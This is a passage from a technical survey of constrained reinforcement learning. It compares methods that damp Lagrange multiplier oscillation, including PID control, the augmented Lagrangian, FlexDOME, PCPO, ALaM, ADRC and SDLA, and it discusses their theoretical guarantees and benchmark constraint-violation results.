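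Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine similar regularisation with a stricter limit that relaxes during training. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, subtracts a safety margin ε_t from the cost limit in episode t. The paper bounds the excess of each policy by

max(0, learning error + (4H/Ξ) τ_t − ε_t)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, Ξ is the Slater margin and τ_t is the regularisation strength. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learning error shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/6). FlexDOME shrinks ε_t and τ_t at the same rate and keeps ε_t large enough to cover the other two terms. After an initial period, the bound is zero in every episode, and total strong violation is constant up to logarithmic factors.

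The safety margin reduces reward in every episode, so the summed reward gap grows as T^(5/6). An earlier regularised method by Kitamura and co-authors has a rate of T^(6/7) for both reward and violation. The next table omits logarithmic factors and constants.

| Algorithm | Strong violation | Summed positive reward gaps | Episodes needed to halve average violation | Last policy converges | Known in advance |
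|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | √K | √K | 4 times | Not proved | A strictly feasible policy and its margin |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | about 16,000 times | Yes | Slater margin |
| FlexDOME (2026) | constant | K^(5/6) | 2 times | Yes | Slater margin |

FlexDOME's constant can be very large because the proof assumes the worst possible violation in every episode until the margin has shrunk enough for the stricter problem to be solvable. The number of episodes this takes grows at least as fast as H⁹, where H is the number of steps per episode. For H = 5, H⁹ is about two million, and it is multiplied by a further factor that depends on the number of states and actions.

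Zuo and colleagues multiplied the safety margin by 10⁻⁵ in their experiments because the theoretical value was too conservative. On random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, FlexDOME kept violation near zero while two other methods oscillated. With a fixed limit, it earned slightly less reward than the method of Kitamura and co-authors. Without the regularisation, it oscillated too. These results support combining a margin with regularisation, but they don't test the margin schedule in the theorem.

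All three algorithms estimate rewards, costs and transitions by counting visits to each state and action, which is impossible for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent in an unknown CMDP cannot explore without ever violating a constraint unless it has further information, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it, so their guarantee covers most episodes rather than all.

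### Tightened limits

FlexDOME's changing margin develops the older idea of a fixed margin. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) trains against a stricter limit, d − κ, so that the remaining error does not push the final policy over the real limit d.

The tightening κ has to cover two errors in the algorithm's averaged estimate of the occupancy measure. The average may slightly violate the stricter limit, and it may not be the exact occupancy measure of any policy, so the policy derived from it can have a different cost. If φ is the known Slater margin and ε is the desired accuracy in reward, each error can be as large as εφ with the theorem's minimum number of samples, so κ is 2εφ. With more samples, κ can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

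The margin φ must be known because tightening the limit by more than φ could leave no permitted policy. Bai and colleagues require the amount of tightening, κ, to be at most φ/2, so at least half of the margin remains. They also use φ to set the range of the multipliers. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for the same accuracy.

A known margin also bounds the lost reward. A mixture that gives a weight of κ/φ to the strictly feasible policy and the rest to π* meets the stricter limit. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its reward is at most κ/φ lower than that of π*. In the robot example, the detour has a margin of 15, so tightening the limit from 25 to 22 requires a weight of 3/15 on the detour, which lowers the reward from 15 to 14.4. If the limit were tightened by more than 15, neither route would be permitted.

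In a test on a small queueing problem, Bai and colleagues set φ to 0.2 and used 100,000 iterations. Their formula for κ contains a constant that the theorem does not specify. They set it to 0.02, which gives a κ of about 0.0075. With this tightening, the average constraint values over 200 runs satisfied the constraints with room to spare, and the reward was similar to that of training without it.

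"Zero violation" in this theorem means that the policy returned at the end satisfies the constraint in expectation over training runs, so an individual run could still return a policy that exceeds the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies produced during training. The algorithm doesn't need to execute those policies, because it assumes a simulator that can produce the next state from any chosen state and action.

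The accounting identity shows why a small tightening can remove signed violation without making training safe. If the multiplier responds to the stricter limit and stays between zero and its cap, the summed excess over the real limit is

(λ_T − λ_0)/η_λ − κT

If λ rises from 0 to 1 over 500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.035, tightening the cost limit by 0.057 is enough to bring the net violation over those rounds to zero. This would hardly change a first round that was 35 over the limit. The multiplier would still need a violation to start rising, and later rounds slightly under the limit would offset that violation in the sum. If the cost continues to swing by 25 on either side of its target, keeping every round within the original limit would require tightening it by 25, which is the entire usual limit.

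### Penalties before the limit

A penalty that depends on the current excess can be large without any earlier violation. The quadratic term in CAL works partly this way. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce PCPO, which replaces the learned multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that steepens as the policy approaches its limit.

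If g is the estimated excess, the barrier is −(1/τ) log(−g) while the policy has room to spare. Its slope acts as the multiplier:

effective λ = 1/(τ × remaining room), up to a maximum of τ

The constant τ is a barrier parameter, unrelated to FlexDOME's regularisation. With τ = 10, the effective multiplier is 0.1 when the room left below the limit is 1, rises to 1 when the room is 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 10 when the room is 0.01. It stays at 10 if the policy exceeds the limit. A policy that starts far over its limit therefore faces the full penalty at once, whereas PPO-Lagrangian would have to build it up gradually.

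This removes the violation that the accounting identity requires, but τ caps the multiplier, so it must exceed the λ the task needs. When it does, the barrier also keeps the policy short of the limit. Without the method's other additions, this lowers the objective by at most 1/τ for one constraint. A larger τ reduces the loss but makes the penalty change more abruptly near the limit. The barrier uses an estimate of the excess, so underestimating the cost would delay the penalty.

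Yang and colleagues contrast this with the Lagrangian method, which they say applies no penalty while the constraint is satisfied. That is true only when λ is zero. When λ is positive, PPO-Lagrangian penalises cost both above and below the limit. The contrast matters most early in training on speed-limited tasks. An untrained walking robot is probably slow enough to satisfy its limit, so λ stays at zero until the robot learns to move too fast.

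The paper also claims that, for any initial policy, PCPO's cumulative violation is lower than that of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without bound. If safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones, this cannot hold for every CMDP, because both methods have zero violation on a task where all policies meet the limit. The claim must depend on conditions missing from the proposition.

### Measurements during training

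OmniSafe's case study examines the distribution of episode costs over whole runs, which comes closer to measuring strong violation than a final average does. It considers the largest violation and how often the cost stays below the limit, using four tasks per comparison, 10 million steps and five seeds. In one comparison, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned the highest rewards, but their costs fluctuated strongly, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O, which adds a penalty for exceeding the limit to PPO's objective, earned slightly less reward but exceeded the limit in a smaller share of episodes.

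The study reports these results in plots and descriptions, without totals. It also removes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could hide the most dangerous episodes. This filtering may not change the ranking of methods, but it makes the plotted extremes an unreliable estimate of the worst cost in training.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on speed-limited robots with six seeds. The table compares it with TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a learned multiplier with a policy-update method older than PPO, and with IPO, another barrier method. Each cell gives the average episode cost with its 95% confidence interval, then the average return.

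| Robot and cost limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | IPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 259 ± 40; 1,307 | 247 ± 10; 1,096 | 239 ± 3; 1,342 |
| Walker, 333 | 295 ± 61; 2,785 | 344 ± 8; 3,138 | 313 ± 18; 3,572 |
| Ant, 465 | 467 ± 110; 3,444 | 505 ± 25; 3,966 | 449 ± 8; 3,752 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 515 ± 294; 3,303 | 476 ± 29; 3,835 | 432 ± 16; 3,747 |

PCPO's average cost and its entire confidence interval were below the limit on each of the four robots. TRPO-Lagrangian's average exceeded the limit on three, although by only 2 units on Ant, and its intervals were much wider. IPO, which also uses a barrier, exceeded the limit on three as well, so a barrier alone was not enough. PCPO also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, so it is difficult to credit the barrier alone for the difference.

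The limits were half the cost of an unconstrained agent, or 10 to 19 times the usual benchmark limit of 25, so these tasks required a smaller change in behaviour than the standard versions. The paper presents violation during training through learning curves and descriptions. Yang and colleagues report that PCPO violated the constraint less and oscillated less than TRPO-Lagrangian on Ant, and that its cost stayed below the limit throughout learning on two circle tasks. They do not report the summed positive excess over the limit for any method.

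### How much violation the theory predicts

That sum would show how much of the violation the theory can explain. If λ rises from 0 to 2 without being clipped over 500 rounds of plain steps with step size 0.035, the accounting identity gives a signed violation of 57, or 0.11 per round. If the cost alternates between roughly 0 and 50 during that run, the strong violation is about 6,250. Only 57 units of this total come from the multiplier's starting value, and the rest comes from oscillation.

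The NPG-PD theorem allows the remaining violation because equal slack in other iterations offsets it. Large violations during a deep run are therefore not evidence that one of the theorem's assumptions has failed. They could occur even with exact gradients, a known Slater margin and the prescribed step sizes, as long as the average violation stayed within the theorem's bound.

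## Multiplier updates designed to damp oscillation

Oscillation caused almost all of the strong violation in the previous section's last example, so changing how λ responds to cost could prevent far more violation than starting λ at a better value. Researchers have borrowed such designs from control engineering and the theory of constrained optimisation. A 2025 result shows that the best-known designs from the two fields are the same algorithm under certain conditions.

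### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a controller that has to hold cost at its limit, much as a thermostat holds a temperature. They use the most common industrial controller, PID, which adds a proportional, an integral and a derivative response. If g_t is the measured excess in round t, the rule is:

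I_t = max(0, I_{t−1} + g_t)

λ_t = max(0, K_P g_t + K_I I_t + K_D max(0, cost_t − cost_{t−1}))

When K_P and K_D are zero, only the integral term remains, and the rule is the plain update with learning rate K_I. λ then depends on all the accumulated past excess and responds only slightly to the current excess, which is why it peaks so late.

Suppose K_I is 0.01, the other two gains are 0.1 and the accumulated excess is 100. If the cost is 5 over the limit and has just risen by 4, λ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If the cost is 5 under the limit and falling, λ is 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. The plain rule would give 1 in both cases.

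The proportional term damps the oscillation. In the scalar loop, it has the same effect as raising the curvature a by K_P c². With a = c = 1, r = 117 and no proportional term, each half-swing is 86% as large as the one before. That figure falls to 75% with K_P = 1 and 16% with K_P = 10, and the oscillation disappears at a K_P of about 21. For a policy with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues show that the term adds damping only to parameter movements that change the cost and never reduces damping.

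A proportional term alone would leave the policy permanently over its cost limit, because λ would be positive only while the cost exceeded the limit. If the task needs λ = 2 and K_P is 1, the cost settles 2 above the limit. The integral term removes this error.

The derivative term responds to rising cost but ignores falling cost. It acts even when the policy is within its limit, so it can slow the increase before a violation occurs. Stooke and colleagues show that a derivative response weakens the existing damping and warn that it may cause instability, so it isn't a substitute for the proportional term.

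### What the original experiments showed

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. On a task where the four-legged Doggo robot presses buttons, the plain rule with K_I = 0.01 oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillation at all four limits while keeping good returns.

They also varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on four tasks, with four runs per setting, and measured strong violation over the whole of training. Adding a proportional term reduced this violation on every task when K_I was below 0.1. On a harder Doggo task with a limit of 50, the term reduced most of the oscillation to the noise level when K_I was above 0.0001. The proportional term therefore makes a much wider range of K_I values workable. The paper presents these results as curves, so the size of the reduction is hard to state exactly.

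Raising the integral gain K_I alone also stopped the oscillation in cost, the result that puzzled Baelde, but at K_I = 0.1 the return fell. At that setting, the weight on cost, λ/(1+λ), swung between its extremes, so the policy kept switching between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high over 40 million steps.

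This control requires tuning three gains instead of one, and Stooke and colleagues set them by hand. The proportional term also passes measurement noise to λ. With K_P = 1 and the standard error of 6.7 from the checkpoint example, noise moves λ by about 6.7 from round to round. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms to reduce this effect, but smoothing adds delay, which reduces the damping.

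The right gains, like λ*, also depend on the reward scale. To avoid retuning the gains when the reward scale changes, Stooke and colleagues introduced the gradient rescaling that Spoor and colleagues later used in their sweeps. On the simplest robot's goal task, this rescaling made the learning curves nearly identical when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Optimisation theorists usually damp the oscillation by changing the objective instead of the multiplier's update. The augmented Lagrangian for a cost limit is

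L_ρ(π, λ) = J_R(π) − [ max(0, λ + ρg)² − λ² ] / (2ρ)

where g is the policy's excess and ρ > 0 sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. When λ + ρg is positive, this equals the ordinary Lagrangian minus ρg²/2. The policy update then uses λ + ρg as the price of cost, as CAL does.

The penalty breaks the tie between the two routes in the robot example. At λ* = 0.2 and with ρ = 0.01, always going straight scores 11.9 and always taking the detour scores 13.9, while the best permitted mixture still scores 15, so maximizing the score at the optimal multiplier now yields the optimal policy.

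### Why PI control is the same method

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, compare the augmented Lagrangian with an optimistic update of the multiplier:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η_λ g_t + ω (g_t − g_{t−1})

When the updates are summed over many rounds, the differences in the last term cancel except for the first and last values. The multiplier is then a constant plus η_λ times the accumulated excess plus ωg_t, which is PI control with K_I = η_λ and K_P = ω.

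In the augmented method, λ is a constant plus η_λ times the accumulated excess, and the policy update adds ρg_t to λ. The policy update therefore uses the same multiplier in both methods if ω = ρ and the starting multipliers match. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, under these conditions, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of policies for problems with equality constraints. The result also holds if Adam or another first-order optimiser updates the policy, because the optimiser receives the same gradients in both methods.

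A CMDP has an inequality constraint, so λ cannot fall below zero. The optimistic method clips λ at zero once per round and the augmented method does so twice, so their paths can differ. They still have the same locally stable solutions, meaning points that attract every run starting close enough. This equivalence requires strict complementary slackness, meaning the policy is either strictly within its limit, or exactly at the limit with λ* positive.

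The equivalence gives PI control a local convergence guarantee that it previously lacked. If PI control starts close enough to a strict local solution that meets the usual regularity conditions, it converges to that solution at a geometric rate, given a large enough ω and small enough step sizes. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove convergence from any starting point only for convex problems with linear equality constraints.

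This is compatible with the lemma in ReLOAD that optimism in the multiplier alone is not enough, because that lemma concerns simultaneous updates in the game xy with ω equal to the step size. In that game, updating the multiplier first, as Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien do, makes the pair converge for any positive ω if the steps are small enough. With a step size of 0.01, the distance to the equilibrium after 10,000 steps is about 61% of the starting distance for ω = 0.01 and less than 1% for ω = 0.1.

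### Solutions that are not saddle points

The Lagrangian of a CMDP is linear in the occupancy measure but not concave in the weights of a neural network. A good constrained policy therefore need not maximise the Lagrangian, even locally, a problem that the tabular theory avoids.

Suppose that near θ = 0, the reward is θ + θ² and the excess is θ. The reward rises with θ, so the best permitted value nearby is θ = 0, and the optimal multiplier λ* is 1. With λ = 1, the Lagrangian is θ + θ² − θ = θ², which has its minimum at the solution. Gradient steps therefore move the policy away from the solution on both sides, whatever the ratio of the step sizes.

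The augmented Lagrangian at the same multiplier value is (1 − ρ/2)θ². If ρ is greater than 2, the solution becomes a local maximum and training can settle there. A proportional gain above 2 has the same effect. The quadratic term can therefore let training reach some solutions it otherwise couldn't, as well as damp oscillation around those it could already reach.

How large ρ must be depends on the curvature at the solution, which is not known in advance. A very large value makes the problem ill-conditioned. In the scalar loop at r = 117 and η_λ = 0.035, a proportional gain of 100 removes the oscillation, but the remaining error takes about 2,900 updates to shrink by a factor of e. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing augmented Lagrangian schedules for ρ, which typically raise it when violations shrink too slowly.

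Their proof assumes exact gradients and a strict local solution, which limits how far it applies to deep RL. In a network with ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, so the network's solutions are not strict. The theorem does not cover this flatness, though it may be harmless.

The equivalence also requires one policy step per multiplier update. PPO takes hundreds of minibatch steps while λ stays fixed, and the equivalence covers only the first. After that, the program optimises the ordinary Lagrangian, which may push the policy away from the solution. The theorem therefore does not cover Stooke and colleagues' experiments with PPO.

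Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend an explicit augmented Lagrangian when the policy takes many steps. Its advantage depends on updating the excess after each step, whereas PPO measures episode cost once per round. CAL can update its estimate more often because it uses cost critics, but errors in the critics then affect the penalty.

### Diffusion policies

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic term to diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts with a random action and removes noise from it in several steps. Unlike the usual Gaussian policy, which has a single peak, it can represent several separate groups of good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

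The ALGD algorithm guides each step using the gradient of a Lagrangian with respect to the action. With the ordinary Lagrangian, early critic errors make this gradient point in many misleading directions, and every swing in λ changes the whole distribution of actions. ALGD instead uses the augmented Lagrangian, which adds curvature near the cost limit. This curvature is in action space, whereas Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's result concerns the policy's parameters.

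Cheng and colleagues also state that the change leaves the optimal policy's distribution unaltered at λ*. This does not hold for CMDPs in general, because ALGD applies the penalty to each action's predicted cost rather than to the policy's average cost. The two versions of the Lagrangian agree for an action whose predicted cost equals the limit, or is within the limit when λ* is zero. In the robot example with ρ = 0.01, applying the penalty to each route separately gives the best permitted mixture a score of 13.1, below the 13.9 for always taking the detour, so the robot would become more cautious than the limit requires.

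The paper also bounds the error from estimating the guiding gradient with N random samples, which shrinks as 1/N. Using 16 samples instead of 2 increased computing time from 5.3 to 5.9 milliseconds on one task. These results concern generating actions from given critics and do not prove that training converges.

ALGD met the cost limit on every navigation and speed-limited task tested, and its multiplier was much steadier than that of a diffusion policy with the ordinary Lagrangian. Adding the quadratic term to soft actor-critic with a Gaussian policy gave no consistent improvement. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that removing the quadratic term from CAL, which also builds on soft actor-critic, caused severe oscillation. CAL also uses a conservative cost estimate, so the benefit of the quadratic term may depend on the quality of that estimate.

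### A price for each state

A single multiplier controls average cost. If the cost must stay within a limit from every state, each state needs its own multiplier, and in a continuous state space a neural network has to output these multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier.

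A network that outputs a multiplier for each state generalises between states, so an update for one state also changes the multiplier in others. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of features, and a hazardous state and a safe one nearby have feature vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.8. A gradient step that raises the multiplier in the hazardous state by 1 also raises it by 0.8 in the safe one. Later training can also erase a multiplier that is still needed. Once the policy avoids a hazard, new data come from other states, and training on them can remove the high multiplier that kept the policy away.

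Their method, ALaM, first computes the price that each sampled state should have:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

Here F(s) is the excess from state s. The program then fits the network to these targets by regression, taking five gradient steps after every 200 policy steps. The policy update includes the quadratic penalty, and ρ rises by 1% at a time, to a maximum of 5, while violations remain too large.

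Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the reward is concave and the excess is convex in the policy, that each policy update finds the exact optimum, and that the network can represent every target exactly. The last assumption rules out the spread of errors between states, the problem that motivated the new method.

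The strict version of the constraint, which allows no future cost, also has a problem. Because cost cannot be negative, no policy can satisfy this constraint with a margin, and the target multiplier in a state can never decrease. The experiments use a looser limit of 0.1, which makes a margin possible.

On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, ALaM had the highest normalised return and the lowest normalised cost on average. A multiplier network trained by ordinary gradient ascent oscillated strongly. PID control of a single multiplier reduced the oscillation but often also lowered the return. Replacing the regression in ALaM with gradient ascent brought back some of the oscillation, so the improvement does not come from the quadratic penalty alone.

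### Active disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC estimates the combined effect of everything it cannot model, here including noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to cancel it.

It also replaces the fixed target with a path that starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. Suppose the cost starts at 60 and is steady, the limit is 25, and the path's speed setting is 0.1 per round. The target is then about 51 after 10 rounds and 26 after 50. This avoids an early jump in λ but allows violations, and following the path exactly would give a total excess of 700. If the cost starts below its limit, the target approaches the limit from below, and λ can rise before the policy exceeds the limit.

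With x for the cost minus its current target, the multiplier is

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂) x + (k₂ + ω) × (rate of change of x) + ωk₁ × (accumulated x) − (second derivative of the target)

where k₁ and k₂ are gains and ω sets the speed of the disturbance estimate. With a constant target, this is exactly PID control. The new elements are therefore the moving target and the way the program chooses ω, which it estimates during training from changes in the measured cost.

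The theory shows that if ω is large enough, ADRC estimates disturbances more accurately and with less delay than integral control. The proof uses a simplified model in which λ directly changes the second derivative of cost. In the scalar loop, λ changes the first derivative, and the size of the effect depends on the policy's learning rate. The model contains no network and no CMDP, so the proof provides little evidence about whether the policy reaches the best permitted reward.

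The next table gives the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded its limit. DDPG and TD3 are algorithms that reuse stored experience.

| Base algorithm | Robot car pushing a box: plain / PID / ADRC | Racing car driving to goals: plain / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

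ADRC had the lowest violation rate in all eight comparisons, although on the driving task with DDPG and TD3, its advantage over PID was within the spread between runs. The lowest rate in the table was still 29%.

Zhang and colleagues present ADRC as less sensitive to tuning than PID. On the driving task with PPO, every ADRC setting they tried beat PID, but the violation rate still depended on k₁, falling from 70% to 20% when k₁ was reduced from 1 to 0.01. Restoring the fixed target raised the violation rate from 33% with the full method to 65%, compared with 79% for PID.

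### A continuous response to the current batch

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a property of the exact multiplier problem. For a fixed policy, the best λ minimizes λ times the unused cost, which is the limit minus the policy's cost. That λ is zero if the policy is within its limit and the maximum allowed value if it is over. Gradient updates avoid switching between these two values only because they take small steps.

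Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) instead chooses the λ between 0 and a maximum that minimises

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − mean cost) + λ²/(2β)

where R and C are the reward and cost of an episode, E is the average over the current batch, and τ and β are fixed settings. The quadratic term makes the solution unique and continuous. A simple numerical search finds it in each round, so the multiplier needs no learning rate. Below its maximum, the solution satisfies

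λ = max(0, β (mean cost + weighted cost − d))

The weighted cost is an average that gives more weight to episodes with high values of R − λC. If every episode costs the same, the two costs are equal and the penalty begins once the cost exceeds half the limit. With a limit of 25 and β = 0.1, λ is 0 at a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at a cost of 25.

Like purely proportional control, this rule has no memory, so the cost settles at a level that depends on the λ the task needs, rather than at the limit. In the same example, the cost settles at 17.5 if the task needs λ = 1 and at 32.5, which is over the limit, if it needs λ = 4. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the optimum of an entropy-regularised problem if β has exactly the right value, but calculating that value requires knowing λ*.

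In their other guarantees, a larger β tightens the bound on the violation but loosens the bound on the lost reward. At γ = 0.99, with costs between 0 and 1 per step and β = 0.1, the bound on the lost reward is 250, but the total discounted reward can be at most 100 if rewards are also between 0 and 1 per step. Convergence also requires β to be small compared with the lowest starting probability of any state, which is very restrictive when there are many states. All of these results are for tabular policies.

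The tests used PPO and soft actor-critic with neural networks, with τ fixed at 1 and β at 0.1. On the speed-limited Ant robot, SDLA reduced the share of updates with a violation from PPO-Lagrangian's 38.7% to 6.7%, with almost the same average reward (3,200 and 3,206). On Walker2d, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The multiplier changed about ten times as much per update, so the cost can stay steady even when the multiplier fluctuates.

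Part of this improvement could come from starting the penalty early, which works like a stricter limit. Yu and colleagues did not test PPO-Lagrangian with a stricter limit. SDLA's use of the current mean cost also helped, since a variant that compared only the weighted cost with a fixed threshold of half the limit had a violation rate of 24.8% on Ant.

SDLA was also tested on HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks at three levels of difficulty in which agents see only camera images. SDLA's average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and its average reward was the highest among the methods that did so. But on one task SDLA earned a reward of 19.5 with a cost of 12.8, while unconstrained PPO earned 9.7 with a cost of 109. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so this gain must come from better exploration or other differences in training. The baseline results came from archived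 runs.

### Where the evidence conflicts

| Method | Source of damping | What the proof covers | Main settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Immediate response to the excess | Local convergence for PI control with exact gradients and one policy step per round | Three gains and the smoothing |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Quadratic penalty in the policy step | The same solutions as PI control | ρ and the multiplier's step size |
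| ALGD | Quadratic penalty on each action | Curvature near the limit and sampling error | ρ, the temperature and the numbers of critics and samples |
| ALaM | Quadratic penalty and regression | Convex problems with exact networks | Maximum ρ, its growth rate and the update interval |
| ADRC | PID response around a moving target | A simplified model of the cost | Two gains and the path's speed |
| SDLA | Continuous response to the current batch | Tabular policies with an entropy bonus | τ, β and the maximum λ |

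None of the four 2026 papers compares its method with the other three. PID has more independent tests, but their results conflict. In the HASARD results, PID earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 settings. It met the cost limit in nine of them and never exceeded it by more than 5%, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in three. By contrast, Spoor and colleagues found that the plain multiplier update met the limit more often than their PID controller.

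The choice of gains could explain much of this difference. Spoor and colleagues used gains of 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues obtained good damping with proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. With a gain of 0.0001, the proportional term changes λ by only 0.0025 when the excess is 25, which is too little to damp oscillation much unless λ* is also very small.

In the tabular comparison by Ding, Wei and colleagues, PID stopped the oscillation, but its reward stayed far below the optimum. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that PI control can come to rest only where the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum hold. In a tabular problem where every action keeps a positive probability and the policy visits every state, such a point is optimal. The controller in that test had therefore probably not converged, even though its learning curve was flat. It may have been moving too slowly for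 the change to show, or it may have driven some action probabilities so close to zero that recovery would take very long.
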